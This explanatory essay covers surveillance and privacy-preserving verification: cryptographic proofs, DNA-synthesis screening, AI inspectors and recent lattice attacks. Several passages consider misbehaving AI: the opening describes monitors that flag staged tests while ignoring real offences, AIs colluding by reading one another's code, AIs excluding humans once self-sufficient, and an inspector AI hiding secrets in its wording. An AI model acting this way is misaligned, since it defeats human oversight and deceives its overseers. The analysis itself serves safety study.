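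People could stage offences to find out which monitors report them, but monitors that recognised the staged offences could report all of those and ignore real ones.

Brin (2026) argues that AIs will see the benefits of holding one another to account. He suggests that they will notice the apparent absence of alien civilizations, conclude that concentrated power ruined most of them, and choose diversity instead. This is a weak basis for safety, since there are many other possible reasons why nobody has found aliens.

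Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes a more basic objection from the writer Michael Anissimov: an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, because human social motives evolved over millions of years and an AI would have them only if somebody deliberately put them there. The post replies that AIs would not need gratitude to join, because the advantages of belonging to a civilization would make it their only rational choice. That is plausible while AIs depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Once they could provide these themselves, they might get the same advantages from a civilization that excluded humans.

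If universal mutual surveillance applied to AIs as well as people, it could help AIs collude, because monitors could read one another's code. It would be safer to let people inspect every AI but show each monitor only the actions of the AIs it watches. The monitors might then miss a plot that was visible only in another AI's code, and the people who could read that code might not understand it.

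## Monitoring that reveals only what is needed

Showing each watcher less could also protect people. In a fully open society, any stranger can look into a family's kitchen, but the stranger only needs to know that nobody there is growing a virus. In a 2018 talk, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that surveillance could become more effective and less intrusive, because a watcher can often learn the fact that matters for safety and nothing else.

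His main example is a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer who opens it to check also sees everything else inside. A bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether there is a bomb, and if it doesn't bark, the bag stays shut. The owner can see that the police are using a dog and can hear whether it barks, so an officer can't easily lie about the result.

How much privacy a sniffer dog protects depends on its accuracy. If it barks at one harmless bag in 1,000, officers checking a million harmless bags will open about 1,000 of them. If it barks at one in five, they will open about 200,000.

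Garfinkel expects software to do the dog's job for many kinds of data. A program could examine recordings and show people only the suspicious ones, or blur faces before anyone sees them. Testers can measure a program's error rate, but hardly anyone knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. A program also has no personal motive to misuse the data. Garfinkel says that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) once spied on former partners often enough to have a slang term for it, "LoveInt".

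Software can also search records without police collecting them. Suppose someone robs three banks, and police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records of the nearest phone masts, which can cover tens of thousands of people. A method published in 2014 gives them only the names that appear in all three sets of records. In a city of a million people where each mast recorded 10,000 phones, about one innocent person would appear in all three sets by chance if people moved independently. A bus driver whose route passed the banks would be more likely to appear.

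### Proofs and calculations on hidden data

Three techniques make such searches possible, and Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, explains them for readers without a technical background.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls, without revealing the number. She secretly puts 30 balls in a bucket and announces that it will hold 37 after she pours in either cup. Bob picks a cup, she pours it in, and they count 37. Bob doesn't know how many balls were in the bucket at the start, so he can't work out how many were in the cup. If the cups held different numbers, her announcement could be right for only one of them, so Bob would have at least an even chance of catching her. After 20 rounds, with a new secret number in the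 bucket each time, she would have less than one chance in a million of going undetected.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose three hospitals have seen 4, 7 and 2 cases of a disease and want to know only the total. The first hospital picks three random numbers that add up to 4, such as 15, −20 and 9. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 13, and no hospital has seen another's count. In 2008, more than 1,000 bidders in a Danish sugar beet auction used multiparty computation to find the winning bids without otherwise revealing what they had offered.

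The answer itself can still reveal a secret. If the first two hospitals share their counts with each other, they can subtract their combined 11 cases from the total of 13 and deduce that the third had 2. Encryption cannot prevent this if the hospitals announce the total.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. In a toy version, a patient disguises the numbers 5 and 8 by adding 100 and 200, which she keeps secret. A company sees only 105 and 208, adds them, and returns 313. The patient then subtracts 300 to get 13. Fully homomorphic schemes can do any calculation on encrypted data, including the ones an AI model needs.

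These methods are slow. In 2021, Garfinkel estimated that multiparty computation made training a deep-learning system about 1,000 times slower, and that fully homomorphic encryption was roughly a billion times less efficient than working on unencrypted data. Having a cheap AI interpret one frame a second of everyone's video would cost about $790 per person per year. If encryption made that 1,000 times more expensive, it would cost $790,000 per person per year, around 50 times world output per person.

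The technology is improving. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts ordinary programs, including four small machine-learning models, into ones that run on encrypted data. But *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) reports that running large language models this way is still far from practical. For now, these methods are better suited to short, exact questions, such as whether two lists share an entry, than to monitoring what happens in a room such as a kitchen.

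### A laboratory that proves what it has not made

Suppose a biology laboratory wants to prove that it has made no pathogen on an official list, without revealing its research. Companies that make DNA to order already face a smaller version of this problem. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders for dangerous sequences while keeping them private. A laboratory could use a similar method for everything its own machines made:

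1. Each DNA-making machine signs a record of every sequence it produces and adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. Software cuts each sequence into short overlapping pieces. A sequence of 3,000 letters contains 2,951 pieces of 50 letters.
3. Several independent organisations each hold part of a secret key. The laboratory disguises its pieces, and the organisations jointly turn each one into a code without seeing the piece itself.
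4. The organisations have already turned pieces of the listed pathogens into codes in the same way, so software can compare the two sets.
5. The laboratory publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the comparison covered the whole log and found no match.

The key is split because anyone who held all of it could compute the codes for every known virus and see which ones the laboratory was studying. Accidental matches would be very rare. There are about 10³⁰ possible pieces of 50 letters, so even if the list contained a billion of them, a random piece would have about one chance in 10²¹ of matching. But real genes are not random, and harmless organisms share some DNA with dangerous relatives, so the people who compile the list would have to leave out the shared pieces.

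The proof covers only machines that keep a log. Garfinkel warns that proving a country has none of a banned material is much harder than proving that something exists. The system could look for hidden machines by comparing the chemicals suppliers sold with the amounts logged machines used. Researchers designed a similar system for Estonia to find tax fraud. It would have used multiparty computation to compare companies' declared sales and purchases without exposing their accounts, but Estonia did not adopt it. The laboratory could also grow a pathogen from an existing sample without making any DNA, so the system would need automatic sequencers to test the incubators and waste there.

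### What an answer can give away

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to mean systems that let each person learn only agreed facts, at agreed times and for agreed purposes. This is hard with ordinary documents, and the paper's example is a driving licence. A customer who shows one at a bar to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card, but a date of birth cut out of the card would not work as proof. Once the bar has copied the card, the customer can't control how the copy is used. A trusted go-between could check the card and tell the bar only whether the customer is old enough, but then somebody has to watch the go-between.

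The laboratory's design meets several of the requirements that Trask and colleagues set out. The disguised pieces hide the research, the machines' signatures show where the records came from, and the final proof shows that the comparison was correct. Ensuring that nobody can infer the hidden data from the answer is harder, and so is deciding who may change the system.

For example, an official who suspected that a company was working on a particular vaccine could add a harmless piece of the relevant virus to the list. A match would confirm the suspicion. Just 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the system would have to limit how many questions officials could ask as well as what they asked about.

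### AI inspectors that delete what they see

Some inspections require judgment as well as a list of DNA sequences to check against. For example, an inspector might have to read laboratory notebooks to judge whether an experiment was making a virus more dangerous. An AI could do this inside a sealed computer, report "pass", "fail" or "unsure", then delete everything it had read. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, which is one reason states are reluctant to admit them.

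Running large models on encrypted data is not yet practical, so the computer would have to decrypt the notebooks, and both sides would have to trust it. The laboratory could supply ten identical computers, and the inspectors could choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the laboratory had tampered with one computer, it would have a one in ten chance of going undetected. If it had tampered with more than one, the inspectors would find at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors can detect tampering by taking a computer apart, which is difficult with modern chips.

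The laboratory would also have reason to worry, because the AI might have hidden instructions to pass on secrets. The AI could hide a good deal of information in the wording of a two-page explanation, but almost none in a one-word verdict. Destroying the computer's memory afterwards would reassure the laboratory more than a promise to delete files.

If the AI reports only a short verdict and promptly deletes the evidence, the people it wrongly accuses can't show where it went wrong, and a worldwide screening might flag millions of innocent people. The system could keep an encrypted copy of the evidence that opens only when the accused and a court each supply half of the key. But the data would then still exist, and somebody might eventually break the encryption.

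### Choosing and changing the questions

Officials can use cryptography to prove that they followed a rule, but not that the rule is good. Garfinkel describes a scheme by Joshua Kroll in which an authority proves that it is applying a rule approved by an auditor, without publishing the rule. Plotters could not study the rule for ways around it, as they could with public detection software. But citizens would have to rely on the auditor to object if the rule was unfair.

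Garfinkel also warns that this kind of surveillance would enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a perfect detector would identify gay people while revealing nothing else about them.

A government could easily widen the questions later. Training a dog to find something new takes time, but a software update could add banned newspapers to a list of pathogens overnight. American courts have held that using a sniffer dog is not a search if the dog is highly accurate, reveals only unlawful activity and does not trespass. Garfinkel thinks similar reasoning could justify software that scans private data. Less intrusive tools could therefore lead to much more surveillance. A constitution could require five out of seven separate bodies, including courts and opposition parties, to approve any change to the questions, but a government that controlled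 five of them could still make any change it wanted.

Encryption also can't ensure that a recording is accurate. If a plotter fools a camera with a picture of an empty kitchen, the system will still produce a valid proof that the kitchen was empty. A neighbour looking through an open archive might notice footage of people carrying equipment into the house at the time. A selective system would catch the contradiction only if its designers had thought to make it compare the two recordings.

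Zero-knowledge proofs may themselves depend on trust. Many of the shortest ones need a setup that also produces a secret, nicknamed "toxic waste", and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. A newer kind needs no such secret, but in 2018 its proofs were about 1,000 times as large.

*The Transparent Society* suggests a simpler alternative: running private calculations on ordinary computers that outsiders can inspect at any time. Nobody could prove mathematically that the results were correct, but they would be "about as indisputable as the moon landing". This would take far less computing power than encrypted computation. However, outsiders would need to be able to check the chips without reading the data on them.

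### When the mathematics weakens

Encryption is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. *It's Not Magic. It's Math* (Sherrard, 2026) explains that homomorphic encryption relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. In one such problem, the attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

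On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers use because it makes encryption faster. The company found the attack using unreleased AI models, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The attack is important because the computation it needs grows slowly. In simplified terms, if *n* measures the size of the structure, the computation needed for an ordinary attack grows like 2ⁿ, while the new one's grows more like *n* to the power log *n*. Doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would multiply the first by a number with 309 digits, but the second by only about two million.

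The attack did not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built, and at the sizes now in use it is much slower than older attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of these standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that standard systems use values of *n* between 256 and 1,024, but the attack has an advantage only when *n* is extremely large. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them.

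The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether better versions will threaten practical systems. Homomorphic encryption could be more vulnerable than the standards, because it often uses structured lattices with *n* above 10,000. The group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a scheme that fails. It also considers Anthropic's results evidence that lattices without the extra structure are secure. Those lattices make encryption less efficient, so a surveillance system that used them would be safer but even more expensive.

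Two days after Anthropic's announcement, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not say which methods were affected, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of cryptography, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The advice also told organisations to look for a related type, pairing-based cryptography, which many short zero-knowledge proofs use. If Valsorda is right and the attacks become practical, a laboratory might be able to forge a proof that it had made nothing on the list.

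In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government will not identify the weakened methods and that the experts who could explain them are keeping quiet. People monitored by a system that used one of those methods could not know whether its guarantees still held.

A system can also fail even when the underlying mathematics is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published designs and found eight that do not do what their designers claim. One was a voting protocol meant to let people hide how they had voted from anyone threatening them, a protection Buterin considers essential to elections. In every case the flaw was in the design, and the hard mathematical problem it relies on remained unsolved.

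In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes such attacks because designers can respond with stronger systems. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. The argument works well for future messages and proofs, since operators can switch to a new scheme, but switching cannot protect recordings that somebody has already copied under the old one. Anyone who had kept encrypted recordings of a country's private life could read all of them once the encryption failed, so deleting recordings would be safer than relying on encryption to protect them forever.

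### Selective disclosure compared with full openness

Selective disclosure means proving a particular fact without revealing the data behind it. It could deter crimes as effectively as full openness, provided people can define those crimes in advance. If software is certain to report a theft, the thief gains nothing from keeping the rest of his life private. But a system that reported only crimes would do little to enforce informal rules. It would not make people keep their promises or help a town punish someone for visiting a shunned friend.

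Full openness could work better than selective monitoring against dangers that nobody has listed. Suppose one plot in 1,000 uses an unlisted method, and a selective system stops all the others. With Bostrom's 8,000 plotters, about eight would succeed. If colleagues who could see everything stopped 90 per cent of the unlisted plots, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.8. This assumes that the colleagues understand what they see and that openness does not teach more plotters how to carry out an attack. A selective system could tell an AI inspector to look for anything that might kill millions, but such a vague instruction would produce more false alarms.

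Selective disclosure is much safer for ordinary people. A violent man cannot use it to find his former wife, and an employer cannot use it to look up what a job applicant said at 15. In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Armstrong argues against relying on secrecy because a little data can reveal a lot. A few location readings can show where someone lives. He would rather give people a record of who uses their data, so that they could sue an insurer that misused it. Selective disclosure cannot prevent such deductions, since it controls only the data inside the system, not what a shop's own cameras record. But the former wife needs protection before the man arrives, and a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

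Full openness has its clearest advantage in restraining rulers. Selective disclosure could expose some misconduct. Multiparty computation, for example, could check whether a minister's phone had repeatedly been near those of contract bidders, without publishing anyone's movements. But officials would strongly influence which questions the system could answer, and outsiders often do not know what to ask until they have seen something odd. Bystanders' videos of Alex Pretti's death mattered because anyone could compare them with the government's account. If the public had received only a report from government software that officers had followed the rules, critics would have had no evidence to check.

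A society could open officials' working lives to everyone and reveal only verdicts about ordinary people. It would then have to decide how much to reveal about political donors and the heads of AI companies, and Brin would expect those with the most to hide to have the most influence over that decision.
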